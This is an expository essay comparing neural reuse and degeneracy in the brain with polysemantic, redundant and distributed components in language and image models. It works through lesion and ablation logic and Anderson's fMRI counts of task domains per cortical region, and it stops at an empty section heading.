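# Neural reuse and degeneracy in brains, and what they imply for polysemantic components in neural networks

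## One region, one function, and its counterpart in neural networks

Neural reuse is the use of one part of the brain for several functions. Degeneracy is the converse, in which several parts with different structures can each produce the same function. Both conflict with an older view that each brain region has only one function. Researchers who study artificial neural networks have a similar problem. They want to describe what each part of a network does, but some parts, which they call polysemantic, respond to several things with no obvious connection. How much these researchers can learn from neuroscience depends on how neuroscientists assigned functions to brain regions and what went wrong.

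### Why one function per region seemed right

The older picture rested on good evidence, mostly from brain injuries. A stroke can destroy a small piece of cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, and take away one ability while sparing others. Aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage, is the classic case, and *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes how neurologists mapped the brain by observing how language broke down. *The LLM Language Network* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) cites studies of patients with damage within the language areas. These patients had serious trouble with language, but their arithmetic, general reasoning and understanding of other people's thoughts were largely intact.

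A single pattern of loss like this is not conclusive, because language may just be more demanding than arithmetic, so that any damage shows up there first. Neuropsychologists therefore look for a double dissociation, in which one patient can no longer do task A but can still do task B, and another patient shows the reverse. A difference in difficulty cannot explain both patterns. The textbook example involves two patients with memory impairments. After surgeons removed tissue in and around the hippocampus on both sides of his brain, the patient known as H.M. could repeat a string of digits normally but formed almost no new lasting memories of facts or events. The patient known as K.F. could reliably repeat only one or two digits, yet he learned lists of words at a normal rate.

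Anderson (2010), in *Neural reuse*, describes anatomical modularity as the view that the mind consists of subsystems with specialized functions, each occupying its own small, well-bounded piece of brain tissue. Few people defend this strong form. Anderson criticizes the looser idea that brain regions are highly selective and that function maps onto local structure in a fairly simple way. He calls this an "idealization" that has long guided research. Researchers don't need to believe it strictly for it to influence which experiments they run and how they describe the results.

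Anderson's first counterexample is Broca's area, a region of the frontal lobe that textbooks associate with language. Imaging studies have also found it active when people prepare movements, put actions in order, recognize or imitate what someone else is doing, and imagine a human body in motion. (Anderson's counts across many studies suggest that Broca's area is not unusual.)

The neuropsychologist Max Coltheart argued in 2001 that his field's success both requires anatomical modules and supports their existence, since without them brain injuries would produce no focal deficits or double dissociations. Anderson thinks the inference is weak. Very selective deficits are the exception after brain injury, and even some of the famous patients had several problems, one of them just more obvious than the rest. More importantly, damage to a system without modules can produce the same patterns. *Artificial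 Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) cites a 1993 demonstration in which David Plaut and Tim Shallice damaged an artificial network and got crossed deficits, although the network had no separate modules for the two abilities. Two tasks can use all the same units but depend on each to different degrees, so the location of the damage determines which task suffers more. A double dissociation therefore shows that two tasks do not depend on the same tissue in the same way, but not that they depend on different tissue.

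### How brain imaging assigns a function

Brain injuries are rare and seldom have neat boundaries, and since the 1990s much of the evidence about healthy brains has come from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). The scanner measures neural activity indirectly, through changes in blood oxygen that follow a rise in local activity by several seconds. The image consists of voxels, boxes commonly two or three millimetres on a side, each measured once every second or two. A voxel of cortex contains hundreds of thousands of neurons.

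Nearly everything a person does in a scanner involves looking, attending and remembering instructions, so raw activity is weak evidence about any one function. Researchers therefore subtract the activity measured during a control task from the activity measured during the task of interest. To find language areas, they show people sentences and lists of non-words, and look for voxels that respond more strongly to the sentences. Activity related to seeing letters, moving the eyes and being alert should be about the same in both conditions and cancel out. Anderson relies on this when he argues for reuse. If a region is active in both language and mathematics experiments after subtraction, the overlap is probably not just because both involve looking at a screen. However, subtraction also hides any region that is equally active in the task and the control, and the choice of control task partly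 determines what function a region appears to have.

Many studies then average over people. Since brains differ in shape, software first warps each one to fit a standard template. Two neighbouring regions whose position varies from person to person will blur together in the average, and the overlap can look like a single region with two functions. Partly for this reason, language researchers often run a short "localizer" experiment on each participant, such as comparing responses to sentences and non-words. They then define that person's language areas by the response, regardless of anatomical position.

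None of this shows that a task needs the region it activates. Testing that requires disrupting the region. Lesions do this permanently, while stimulation does it briefly, with either a magnetic pulse through the skull or a weak current applied to exposed cortex during surgery, which can stop a patient in mid-sentence. Both methods are imprecise. Stroke damage doesn't follow functional boundaries and cuts fibres that merely pass through the area, and the brain reorganizes over the following months. The effects of stimulation spread to neighbouring regions.

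### The parts of a transformer

The transformer is the design behind most current language models. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then revises these lists. Every layer computes an update and adds it to what is already there, a running total that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, call the residual stream. In simplified notation, for layer *l*:

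*h*(*l*) = *h*(*l* − 1) + attention output + MLP output

The attention output comes from multiple attention heads working in parallel, each of which moves information between positions in the text. In "the river bank", a head can carry information from "river" to "bank", which helps determine what "bank" means. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on one position at a time. It expands that position's list of numbers into a longer one, passes each number through a simple nonlinear function, and compresses the result back to the original length. Each entry in the longer list is a neuron, and its value for a given token is its activation. In *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025), "fired" means that a neuron's activation is positive.

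Neurons, heads and layers are components, which an engineer can point to without knowing what they do. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the plural number of a noun. The network often represents a feature as a direction in the space of activations, meaning a fixed pattern across many numbers. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) object that researchers also use "feature" for the internal pattern itself, which confuses what a network represents with where it represents it. A circuit is a subset of components and connections that accounts for a given behaviour. One well-known circuit uses two attention heads in different layers to continue repeated sequences. One head marks each token with the token before it, and the other uses those marks to find what followed the current token the last time it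 appeared.

### Labelling a part and testing the label

The usual way to label a neuron is to run many inputs through the network, collect those that excite the neuron most, and look for what they share. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, used this method on InceptionV1, an image classifier, along with artificial test images and tuning curves, which plot the response as the stimulus gradually changes. They note that these are classic methods of visual neuroscience. The method works well for many neurons. Some respond to curves at a particular angle, and one responds to dog heads in any pose. Programs can now write the labels too. For example, *NeuronScope* (2026) describes one neuron in the language model Llama-3.1-8B as responding to the names of towns, cities and other populated places worldwide.

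Other neurons respond to seemingly unrelated things. Olah and colleagues found one in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They checked whether a subtle shared property explained this, and concluded that the neuron detects whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts separately. *PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024) studied another image classifier, ResNet-50, using the 100 images that most strongly activated each neuron in its next-to-last layer. Neuron 1929 responds to lipstick and wild boar, and neuron 1381 to printed letters and orcas. Neither network is a transformer, but polysemantic neurons are common in transformers too. One proposed explanation is that networks represent more features than they can keep separate.

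Inputs that seem unrelated can share a visual feature. ResNet-50's neuron 271 responds to both dogs and toy windmills, and dog ears and windmill blades are both triangular. Dreyer and colleagues also found that most of the layer's 2,048 neurons were fairly consistent, with stronger signs of mixing in a few hundred. This count is rough because they used a second network to measure visual similarity, and that measure wrongly separated the dogs from the windmills.

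Like a brain scan, a list of the inputs that excite a component shows what goes along with its activity but not what the activity is for. The counterpart of a lesion is ablation. Researchers remove a component, or replace its output with a reference value such as zero, an average, or the value from a different input, and see what the network can no longer do. Barez and colleagues set out three quantities to measure.

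- Necessity is 1 minus the ratio of performance after ablation to normal performance. If a model normally gets 80% of answers right and gets 20% right without the component, necessity is 0.75.
- Sufficiency reverses the operation. It is the share of normal performance that survives when everything except the component is replaced.
- Specificity is the effect on the target behaviour divided by the summed effects on that behaviour and a set of control behaviours. A drop of 30 points on the target and 10 on each of two controls gives 0.6.

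AlKhamissi and colleagues applied the full neuroscientific procedure to language models. They showed each model 240 sentences and 240 strings of non-words, then ablated the 1% of units whose responses differed most between the two. After this ablation, Mistral-7B continued "The quick brown fox" by repeating the word "fool". When the same number of randomly chosen units were ablated instead, it completed the sentence normally, with the fox jumping over the lazy dog. Across ten models, ablating as little as 0.125% of units selected this way markedly lowered scores on language tests.

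This result is impressive, but it does not quite establish a language network. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) objects that setting units to zero can push a network into a state it never normally enters, and that the localizer may have found outliers, units with extreme values whose removal would badly impair almost any task. The random control does not rule this out, because a random sample of units will seldom contain many outliers. A later study by some of the same researchers strengthens the concern. In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) found that ablating units with low activation sometimes did more damage than ablating highly active ones. They also found that units selected by the mathematics localizer often mattered more for reasoning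 about other minds than units selected for that task.

The best current evidence for specialization uses a different method. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) studied 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, social reasoning and physical reasoning. They estimated how much each neuron contributed to the right answer, rather than how active it was, and ablated the top 0.1% by substituting values from a closely matched problem with a different answer. Averaged over six models, accuracy fell by 25.9% on other tasks in the same domain and by 2.5% on tasks in other domains. Any account of sharing in networks has to accommodate this selectivity, but the selective units are scattered groups of neurons. Even two tasks from the same domain had an average overlap of only 12.9% between their top neurons, so the finding does not show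 that single neurons have single functions.

### What a precedent has to show

Using the brain as a precedent means applying to neural networks a lesson that neuroscientists drew from certain facts about brains. The lesson transfers only if those facts also hold in networks. A similar conclusion about both systems doesn't show that they do, because the conclusion may hold in each for different reasons.

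Some lessons from neuroscience apply readily to neural networks. The warning that a double dissociation does not prove separate modules rested partly on experiments with artificial networks in the first place. Other lessons do not apply. Neuroscientists have learned to be careful when one voxel responds to two tasks, because it may contain two separate populations of neurons. Researchers can read an artificial neuron's activation exactly, so coarse measurement cannot explain why one neuron responds to both lipstick and wild boar. The brain's energy budget is also a poor guide to artificial networks. Neural activity uses a lot of energy, and one explanation of specialized regions is that they let most of the brain stay quiet. Han and colleagues note that nothing in the training of their models penalizes the number of active neurons, so the specialization they found must have some other cause.

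Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, argue that the analogy with biological neurons, which are physical objects, misled early interpretability researchers into assuming that a position in a list of numbers must be a natural unit too. This seems right for the residual stream, where AlKhamissi and colleagues ablated individual positions, because no operation there singles those positions out, as Barez and colleagues explain. It is less convincing for MLP neurons, because the nonlinear function acts on each of them separately.

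The facts also have to hold when the method changes. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) tested 17 language models for a double dissociation between Chinese and English by ablating the neurons most selective for each language. Only five models showed the full dissociation. When the researchers ranked the neurons by a different measure of selectivity, the asymmetry between the two languages changed direction.

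## Reuse, degeneracy, distributed coding and polysemanticity told apart

Researchers use "shared", "distributed" and "redundant" for several different arrangements of parts in both brains and neural networks. These arrangements all depart from the idea of one function per part, but damage affects each one differently, so a comparison between brains and networks has to keep them separate.

### A table of components and functions

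Suppose we make a table with a system's components as rows and its functions as columns, and mark each cell where the component contributes to the function. If components and functions matched one to one, each row and column would contain a single mark.

Several marks in one row mean reuse. *Degeneracy* and *redundancy* concern the columns, where several marks are ambiguous. The function may need all of the marked components together, or any one of them may be enough. In the second case the components may be identical copies, which is redundancy, or differ in structure, which is degeneracy. *Network, degeneracy and bow tie* uses boats to illustrate the difference: two engines are redundant, while sails and oars are degenerate. Sajid, Parr and colleagues (2020), in *Degeneracy and Redundancy in Active Inference*, give the example of lifting a cup with either hand. (They define both terms with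 information theory, and by "redundancy" they mean inefficiency, such as using two hands when one would do.)

Here is a small example with three components and three functions.

| | Function X | Function Y | Function Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component A | ✓ | | ✓ |
| Component B | ✓ | ✓ | |
| Component C | | ✓ | ✓ |

Suppose components A, B and C each contribute to two of the functions X, Y and Z, and each function has two contributors. X needs both A and B, either B or C can produce Y alone, and A and C each supply half of Z. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) calls these three arrangements AND, OR and ADDER gates.

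The marks don't show which arrangement holds in which column. Each of the three columns has three possible arrangements, so 27 different systems fit this table. In one, every function needs both of its components, so losing any one component abolishes two functions. In another, either of a function's two components is enough, so losing one abolishes nothing. "Many-to-many mapping" accurately describes all 27 systems, so the term alone isn't enough to predict what losing a component would do.

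### Ablating one component, then two

The next table gives the results of every single and double ablation, as a percentage of normal performance.

| Removed | X (needs A and B) | Y (B or C is enough) | Z (A and C add half each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| A | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| B | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| C | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| A and B | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| A and C | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| B and C | 0 | 0 | 50 |

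A researcher who ran only the single ablations would conclude that Y depends on none of the three components, that B works only for X, and that C works only for Z. They would miss two cases of reuse as well as the degeneracy. The single ablations also produce a misleading double dissociation, because removing B abolishes X and spares Z, while removing C halves Z and spares X. X and Z therefore appear to have separate machinery, but A contributes to both. *On imputing function to structure from the behavioural effects of brain lesions* reports that every conventional kind of inference from lesions, including double dissociation, readily assigned functions to the wrong structures.

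With only three components, removing two also tests the third by itself. Y survives when only B or only C is left, so each seems to be enough for Y. But Y would also survive both ablations if it depended on something outside the table. Only removing B and C together rules that out.

A simple subtraction separates the three arrangements. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, define the interaction between two components as follows:

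interaction = loss with both removed − loss with only the first removed − loss with only the second removed

For A and B on function X, this is 100 − 100 − 100 = −100. For B and C on Y it is 100 − 0 − 0 = +100, and for A and C on Z it is 100 − 50 − 50 = 0. Neurologists call the positive case a superadditive effect of lesions, which Sajid and colleagues attribute to degeneracy.

The necessity and sufficiency scores that Barez and colleagues proposed give a similar separation. A has necessity 1 and sufficiency 0 for X, B has 0 and 1 for Y, and A has 0.5 and 0.5 for Z. *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* recounts that brain researchers once hoped to combine lesion studies, which would identify the regions a task needs, with imaging, which would identify the regions that are enough for it. In *Delineating Necessary and Sufficient Neural Systems with Functional Imaging Studies*,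 Price, Mummery and Moore (1999) scanned patients with brain damage to find areas that are jointly necessary and sufficient, using judgments about similarity of meaning as their example. But because of degeneracy, no single region is necessary for a function like Y, and the field had to accept that "there may be no necessary and sufficient brain area".

Price and Friston later suggested grading a function's degeneracy by the smallest number of areas whose removal abolishes it, and *How cognitive neuroscience could be more biological* discusses their proposal. The number is 1 for X and 2 for Y. It is also 2 for Z, even though neither A nor C alone can produce Z normally, so partial losses need to be reported alongside the count.

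### The same patterns in trained networks

Chen and colleagues looked for these arrangements among the connections of GPT-2 small, an early language model. Their main task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". The usual search for a circuit starts from a normal run and replaces one activation at a time with its value from an altered prompt. This misses alternatives, because when one is replaced, the other still works. If the search discards connections that seem useless as it goes, it removes whichever alternative it tests first, and the remaining one then appears indispensable. The reverse search starts from the altered prompt and restores one normal activation at a time. It finds alternatives but misses components that work only in combination.

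Chen and colleagues ran both searches and classified each connection by which search found it. They then removed one or two connections into the same component. For AND connections, removing two did about as much damage as removing one. Removing one OR connection did little damage, while removing a second ADDER connection added substantially to the damage. This mostly checks consistency, since they had used similar interventions to classify the connections. A comparison with earlier work on the same circuit is more informative. OR connections came almost exclusively from components with the same known role, while AND connections usually joined components with different roles.

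The circuit also contains an example of function Y. Three attention heads, called name movers, help write "Mary" as the answer. Gong and colleagues report that ablating all three changes the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one, originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the three heads and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

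Gong and colleagues measure how much a component's effect grows after a chosen set of other components is removed. In their worked example, A and C look equally irrelevant to Y in the intact system. Once B is removed, ablating C causes a 100-point drop, while ablating A still has no effect. Gong and colleagues also prove that no score based on one component at a time in the intact model can always distinguish a fully dormant backup from a component that does nothing. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) makes the same point in philosophical terms. If "X caused Y" means that Y would not have happened without X, then when two causes are each sufficient for an effect, neither seems to have caused it.

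Some groups of components mix these arrangements, and a list of a group's members doesn't show which of them are replaceable. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) tested all 64 subsets of a group of six neurons associated with "an" before a vowel. The researchers silenced nearly all the other MLP neurons in the same layers and measured the change in the model's predictions by KL divergence, which is zero when the predictions are unchanged. The neuron with the strongest effect in isolation was replaceable, since removing it from the full group barely changed the prediction. Keeping only two other neurons from the group gave a divergence of about 0.2. In a second group, which copies text from earlier in the prompt, removing one neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

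### What ablation leaves open

The results for Y would be the same whether C were an exact copy of B or built quite differently. We can tell these cases apart by inspecting the structure or by changing the conditions. *Networked buffering* explains that degenerate components behave alike in some conditions but not in others. If a boat has both oars and sails, losing the oars matters little in a good wind but leaves it stranded in a calm. Losing one of two identical engines has the same effect in any weather. In a language model, we can change the conditions by repeating the ablation on different kinds of prompt.

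Whether two components look degenerate can also depend on the score. Imagine that two heads each add 2 points to the margin by which the right answer beats the wrong one, and that nothing else affects the margin. Removing one head halves the margin, but the model still answers correctly. Removing both reduces the margin to zero, so the model no longer favors the right answer. The heads are additive when measured by margin, like A and C on Z, but they look like alternatives when measured by accuracy. A researcher using accuracy could therefore report degeneracy when the margin was only larger than a correct answer requires.

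In living brains, the result also depends on how long a manipulation lasts. Yeon, Takeishi and Sengupta (2021), in *Chronic vs acute manipulations reveal degeneracy in a thermosensory neuron network*, studied how hunger changes a worm's movement towards warmer or cooler places. Brief manipulations had identified neurons that this change requires, but when the researchers silenced the same neurons chronically, other mechanisms compensated. The column for this behaviour would therefore look like X in one experiment and Y in the other.

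Testing every combination becomes impractical as the number of components grows. *Synthetic ablations in the C. elegans nervous system* used a computer model of the worm's wiring to test combinations of 279 neurons, which form 38,781 pairs and 3,580,779 triples. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) studied a model with 250,880 MLP neurons, which form about 31 billion pairs.

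That study also found that the effects of ablating single neurons were too small to measure. The median effect on the model's written reasoning was 0.000024, below the 0.0001 that rounding errors could produce. In 50 groups of 100 neurons, the individual effects always summed to a negative number, suggesting that removing the group should help. Removing the whole group did harm in 90% of cases. Individual neurons in a model of this size may not have clean percentages like those in the worked example.

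### Responding and contributing

The marks in the table stand for contributions. Polysemanticity is about responses, meaning the inputs that make a component active. In a transformer the two depend on different weights. In simplified form, a neuron's activation is

*a* = *f*(*w*(in) · *h*)

where *h* is the list of numbers arriving from the residual stream, *w*(in) holds the neuron's incoming weights and *f* is the nonlinear function. The neuron then adds *a* × *w*(out) to the residual stream. If its outgoing weights were all zero, a neuron could respond perfectly to the names of towns and have no effect on anything.

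Trained networks contain less extreme cases. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) identified neurons selective for a phrase's role in a sentence, such as giving a time or place. Disabling the time-selective neurons lowered scores on time phrases by 2.4% to 4.9%, but disabling those selective for location or manner had almost no effect on the corresponding scores. The researchers trained the models further after disabling the neurons, so other components could have taken over, much as in the chronically silenced worms. A dormant backup could also explain the result, so it does not show that the location and manner neurons normally contribute nothing.

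Further evidence comes from sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that re-express a model's activations as combinations of many directions, few of them active at once. Researchers treat each direction as a candidate feature. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) distinguishes input features, which capture patterns in the text, from output features, which influence the next token, and finds that a feature rarely plays both roles. One feature responded strongly to the token "primary", but amplifying it did not make the model write about primary things in any useful way, and at high strength the model just repeated "school". Wu and colleagues draw the same distinction for neurons selective for a language, which can be very active without the model's performance depending on them.

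The labels given to responses can also be unreliable. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 experiment in which the examples that most strongly activated random directions in activation space looked coherent about as often as those for trained neurons. The paper also points out that polysemanticity does not imply superposition, because rotating perfectly separate feature directions is enough to make neurons polysemantic.

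A component can also be reused without being polysemantic, when it has one kind of response but many uses. The copying head in the circuit for repeated sequences always performs the same operation, which can help a model repeat an unusual surname, continue a table or reuse a variable name in a program. *Methodological issues and controversies in research on cognitive disorders* describes a similar case in the brain, an area of the left parietal lobe that plays a part in assembling a chair, telling left from right, subtracting 6 from 11 and understanding "the father's brother". The proposed common operation is spatial reasoning.

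Whether this counts as reuse depends on what the columns represent. The parietal area has many marks if each column is a task, but it may have only one if each column is a basic operation. The second description is simpler, but "spatial reasoning" is broad enough to fit many tasks after the fact. To be convincing, that description should predict a task that the area would serve and one that it would not.

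### Polysemantic neurons and robustness

Even if many neurons respond to several features, each feature need not be spread over many neurons, and the network may not tolerate the loss of a few. Confusing these relations makes both conclusions seem to follow.

The first step fails because neurons can be polysemantic without any feature being spread across several of them. If three neurons each respond to two features and share none, every neuron is polysemantic, but each feature has only one neuron, so losing a neuron loses two features. Even if each feature did involve many neurons, the network might need all of them, just as X needs both A and B. Polysemanticity describes how single components respond, which doesn't determine whether the rest of a column is enough when one component is lost, as robustness requires.

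The argument does have some basis in distributed codes, in which each representation is a pattern over many components and each component takes part in many patterns. Such a code often behaves like Z with far more contributors, so small losses degrade the pattern without destroying it. *Using a Simple Neural Network to Delineate Some Principles* silenced a random 10% to 75% of the neurons in each layer of a network that chose between offers. Performance declined gradually, and it fell most on difficult choices.

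Random damage is a mild test, though. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) searched several language models for the neurons that mattered most. Masking any one of them did very little, but masking the whole small set made the models collapse suddenly. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the circuit for distinguishing living from non-living things, searched again, and found no strong, compact replacement. That doesn't prove fragility, because the search could have missed a backup spread over a much larger set of connections.

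## How many tasks a cortical region serves

Anderson used more than a thousand brain-imaging experiments to estimate how many kinds of task each part of the human cortex contributes to. He found that almost every region responds during several kinds of task, and concluded that reuse is normal. His critics think that such counts combine neighbouring specialized areas. Part of the disagreement is about simple statistics, and much of the rest is about what researchers average over.

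### The massive redeployment hypothesis

Anderson expects that when a new ability would help an animal survive, evolution will often combine existing circuits in a new way, because this requires less new tissue than building a new circuit. He calls this the massive redeployment hypothesis. On his account, a region performs much the same low-level operation, which he calls its working, in all the tasks that use it.

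Anderson thinks a circuit suited to one job can turn out to suit another because evolution is good at searching through many available parts for a few that happen to help, unlike an engineer who has to imagine new uses for a given part. He also thinks tasks that share a circuit can usually take turns rather than interfere with each other, since animals rarely face a storm, a predator and a food shortage at the same moment. Bottlenecks do appear when people operate complicated machinery, because they have to handle many demands at once.

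If the hypothesis is right, a typical region should serve very different kinds of task. Regions that evolved earlier should serve more of them, because they have been available for longer. Recently evolved abilities should draw on widely scattered regions, since the useful parts are unlikely to be next to each other. If evolution had instead built a dedicated circuit for each ability, we would expect each circuit's parts to be close together, to keep the wiring short.

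Researchers don't agree on which cortical areas are oldest, so Anderson assumed that areas further back in the brain are older, which he admits is an oversimplification. As he predicted, regions further back had more uses. The correlation between how far forward a region lies and the number of tasks that activate it was −0.412 in one dataset, and the correlation with the number of task domains was −0.312 in a larger one. Position accounted for only about 17% and 10% of the variation, respectively. Anderson still finds this striking, because on the traditional view the visual areas at the back of the brain should be the most specialized.

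In a commentary on the article, Daniela Aisenberg and Avishai Henik dispute the assumption that older areas are reused more. They write that the frontal lobes, which are relatively new, seem to perform more functions than older areas because they are widely connected. The correlations also use raw counts, so they could partly reflect how often experiments activate the back of the brain.

The results on scatter are more consistent. Language used the most widely scattered regions, followed by reasoning, memory, emotion, mental imagery, visual perception, action and attention. Only some of these differences were statistically significant, including language's differences from visual perception, action and attention. Anderson also takes the scatter as evidence that regions cannot do just any job, because otherwise a new ability would use neighbouring regions, which need less wiring to connect.

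Other theories of reuse have a narrower scope than Anderson's. In Vittorio Gallese's neural exploitation hypothesis, circuits for perceiving and moving took on new roles in language and reasoning. On this view, a listener understands "He grasped the cup" by imagining the action, using circuits that control grasping. Susan Hurley's shared circuits model begins with a feedback loop that guides movement. Higher layers apply the same loop to other people's actions, and then to hypothetical actions. Stanislas Dehaene's neuronal recycling theory concerns skills learned within a lifetime, such as reading. Anderson's claim covers the whole cortex, so he needs evidence of reuse well beyond perception and action.

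### Counting domains in 1,469 experiments

That evidence comes from NICAM, a database of 2,603 fMRI experiments on healthy adults. It lists where in the brain each experiment found activity after subtracting the activity in a control condition. Anderson sorted the experiments into eleven domains: three for action (performing, inhibiting and observing it), two for perception (vision and hearing), and one each for language, mathematics, reasoning, memory, attention and emotion. He excluded any experiment that belonged to more than one domain.

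He then divided the cortex into 998 regions of about 1.5 square centimetres each and assigned each activation to the region with the nearest centre, leaving out activations more than 13 millimetres from any centre. This left 1,469 experiments with 10,701 activations. He repeated the count with 66 larger regions.

| | Small regions | Large regions |
|---|---|---|
| Active in at least one domain | 968 | 66 |
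| Active in two or more domains | 889 (91.8%) | 65 (98.5%) |
| Average number of domains | 4.32 | 9.09 |

Reuse also occurred outside perception and action. Of the 196 small regions active in neither perception nor action, 143 (73%) were active in at least two of the six remaining domains. This is a problem for any theory that traces all reuse to sensory and motor circuits.

Anderson also found that regions active in perception or action had more uses than other regions, which he attributes to their greater age. A simpler explanation is that the more activations a region has, the more likely it is that one of them comes from a perception or action experiment, and the more domains those activations probably span.

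Researchers might also have put their experiments in the wrong domains, which would create false overlaps. Anderson and Tony Chemero looked for another way of grouping the experiments that would remove the overlaps and found none, but they had not worked out how far a better grouping could reduce the overlaps.

### What the count can show

An average of 4.32 domains sounds like a lot, but it needs a baseline. The 968 active small regions had about 11 activations each. Suppose that a region has no preferences, so that each of its 11 activations is equally likely to come from any domain, independently of the others. The chance that a particular domain contributes none of them is (10/11)^11, or about 0.35. The expected number of domains is therefore

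11 × (1 − 0.35) ≈ 7.1

The observed average is well below this, so the count does not suggest that small regions respond equally to all tasks. But because the assumptions are unrealistic, it doesn't prove that they respond more to some tasks than others. Some domains have more experiments than others, and one experiment can produce several activations in the same region. Activations are also unevenly spread over the cortex. If half of the regions had 2 activations and the other half had 20, the average number of activations would still be 11, but the expected number of domains would fall to about 5.6.

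The large regions raise the opposite problem. If the same activations fall into 66 regions, each gets about 162. A region with that many activations, 90% from language experiments and 1% from each of the other ten domains, would show activity in about 9.0 domains on average, nearly the same as Anderson's average of 9.09. A few misplaced activations or badly matched control tasks could supply the 10% from outside language. The count is evidence against regions that never respond outside one domain, but it can't distinguish a region with many equal uses from one with a single main use and a few stray responses.

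A lack of data can also make a region look specialized. The left frontal pole was the only large region active in just one domain, memory. Anderson and Pessoa (2011) analysed 1,138 experiments in *Quantifying the diversity of neural activations in individual brain regions*, and none activated the left frontal pole.

### Measuring diversity

The proportions are more informative than the count. Anderson, Kinnison and Pessoa (2013), in *Describing functional diversity of brain regions and brain networks*, described each region by the share of its activations that came from each domain, which they called its functional fingerprint. They measured diversity by entropy:

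*H* = −Σ *p*(*i*) ln *p*(*i*)

Here *p*(*i*) is the share from domain *i*. Entropy is zero when all the activations come from one domain and highest when every domain contributes equally. Anderson and Pessoa's earlier, similar measure divides the standard deviation of the shares by its largest possible value and subtracts the result from 1. The table compares the two measures for eleven domains, with entropy divided by its maximum so that both run from 0 to 1. The two real regions come from the 2011 paper.

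| Where the activations come from | 2011 measure | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| One domain only | 0 | 0 |
| 90% from one domain, 1% from each of the others | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| Small part of the right supramarginal gyrus | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Left inferior temporal cortex | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| All domains equally | 1 | 1 |

The imaginary language region scores 0.11 on the 2011 measure, while large regions averaged 0.70, so real large regions are much more mixed than the count alone could show. In the left inferior temporal cortex, for example, language accounted for 34% of the activations, while explicit memory, working memory and reasoning accounted for 12% each.

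The scores also varied widely. The right inferior parietal cortex scored 0.89, and the right transverse temporal cortex, which contains the primary auditory area, scored 0.36. Of 595 small regions with enough data, only two scored zero, and both were active only when people carried out movements.

Small regions averaged 0.52, lower than large regions partly because they had less data, so the gap in scores exaggerates any difference in specialization. A region with no preferences and *n* independent activations has an expected score of roughly 1 − 1/√*n*. That is about 0.69 for 10.67 experiments, the average for small regions, and 0.90 for 100 experiments. Anderson and Pessoa found that regions with more experiments scored higher, with correlations of 0.50 for large regions and 0.46 for small ones, and they left open whether more data would raise the scores further. The averages for large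 and small regions are both below these baselines, so most regions appear to have preferences without being dedicated to one domain.

If all eleven task domains are equally likely beforehand, each has a probability of about 9%. Activity in a region raises the probability of that region's most common domain to about 29% for an average large region, 40% for an average small region, and 60% for the left amygdala. A researcher who infers what a person was doing from activity in one region will therefore often be wrong.

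The 2013 study extended the comparison to networks, sets of regions that tend to be active together. Some networks consisted of regions with similar fingerprints, while others combined quite different regions. Anderson and colleagues describe the fingerprints as tendencies, and so avoid claiming that any region has a particular function.

### Broca's area and averaging over people

The most diverse small region in the 2011 analysis was in the left pars triangularis, part of Broca's area. It was active in 15 tasks from eight domains. In an earlier analysis, which Anderson and Pessoa summarize, Russell Poldrack used 3,222 imaging studies from another database, BrainMap. He found that tasks unrelated to language activated Broca's area more often than language tasks did. That comparison depends partly on how many studies of each kind the database holds, but Poldrack adjusted for this and still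 found only fairly weak evidence that Broca's area is a language region.

Localists, who think that many areas are specialized, attribute such results to averaging across people, which blurs the differences between them. Suppose that ten brains are aligned, and the tissue at one location responds only to language in six of them and only to difficult problems of any kind in the other four. In the group average, this location responds to both language and arithmetic, although it doesn't respond to both in any one person. Anderson's regions are even more prone to this blurring, because they combine activations from different people and different laboratories in areas more than a centimetre across.

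Fedorenko, Duncan and Kanwisher (2012), in *Language-Selective and Domain-General Regions Lie Side by Side within Broca's Area*, avoided the problem by analysing each person separately. Some subregions responded quite specifically to language, and the subregions surrounding them responded to many kinds of task. Fedorenko and Blank (2020), in *Broca's Area Is Not a Natural Kind*, conclude that claims about Broca's area should be restated in terms of these parts. Such close neighbours are not unusual. Braga, Van Dijk and Eldaief, in *Parallel distributed networks resolved at high resolution reveal close juxtaposition*, found two separate networks side by side within single folds of the cortex.

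This reply weakens Anderson's evidence about Broca's area, but reuse still occurs there and elsewhere in the brain. The surrounding subregions belong to what Fedorenko (2013) calls the multiple-demand system, a set of frontal and parietal regions whose activity rises during a wide range of complex tasks. Both sides therefore accept that some regions serve many tasks, but disagree about how common they are. To settle this, researchers would need to scan the same people on tasks from all eleven domains and count the overlaps within each person.

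### The language network

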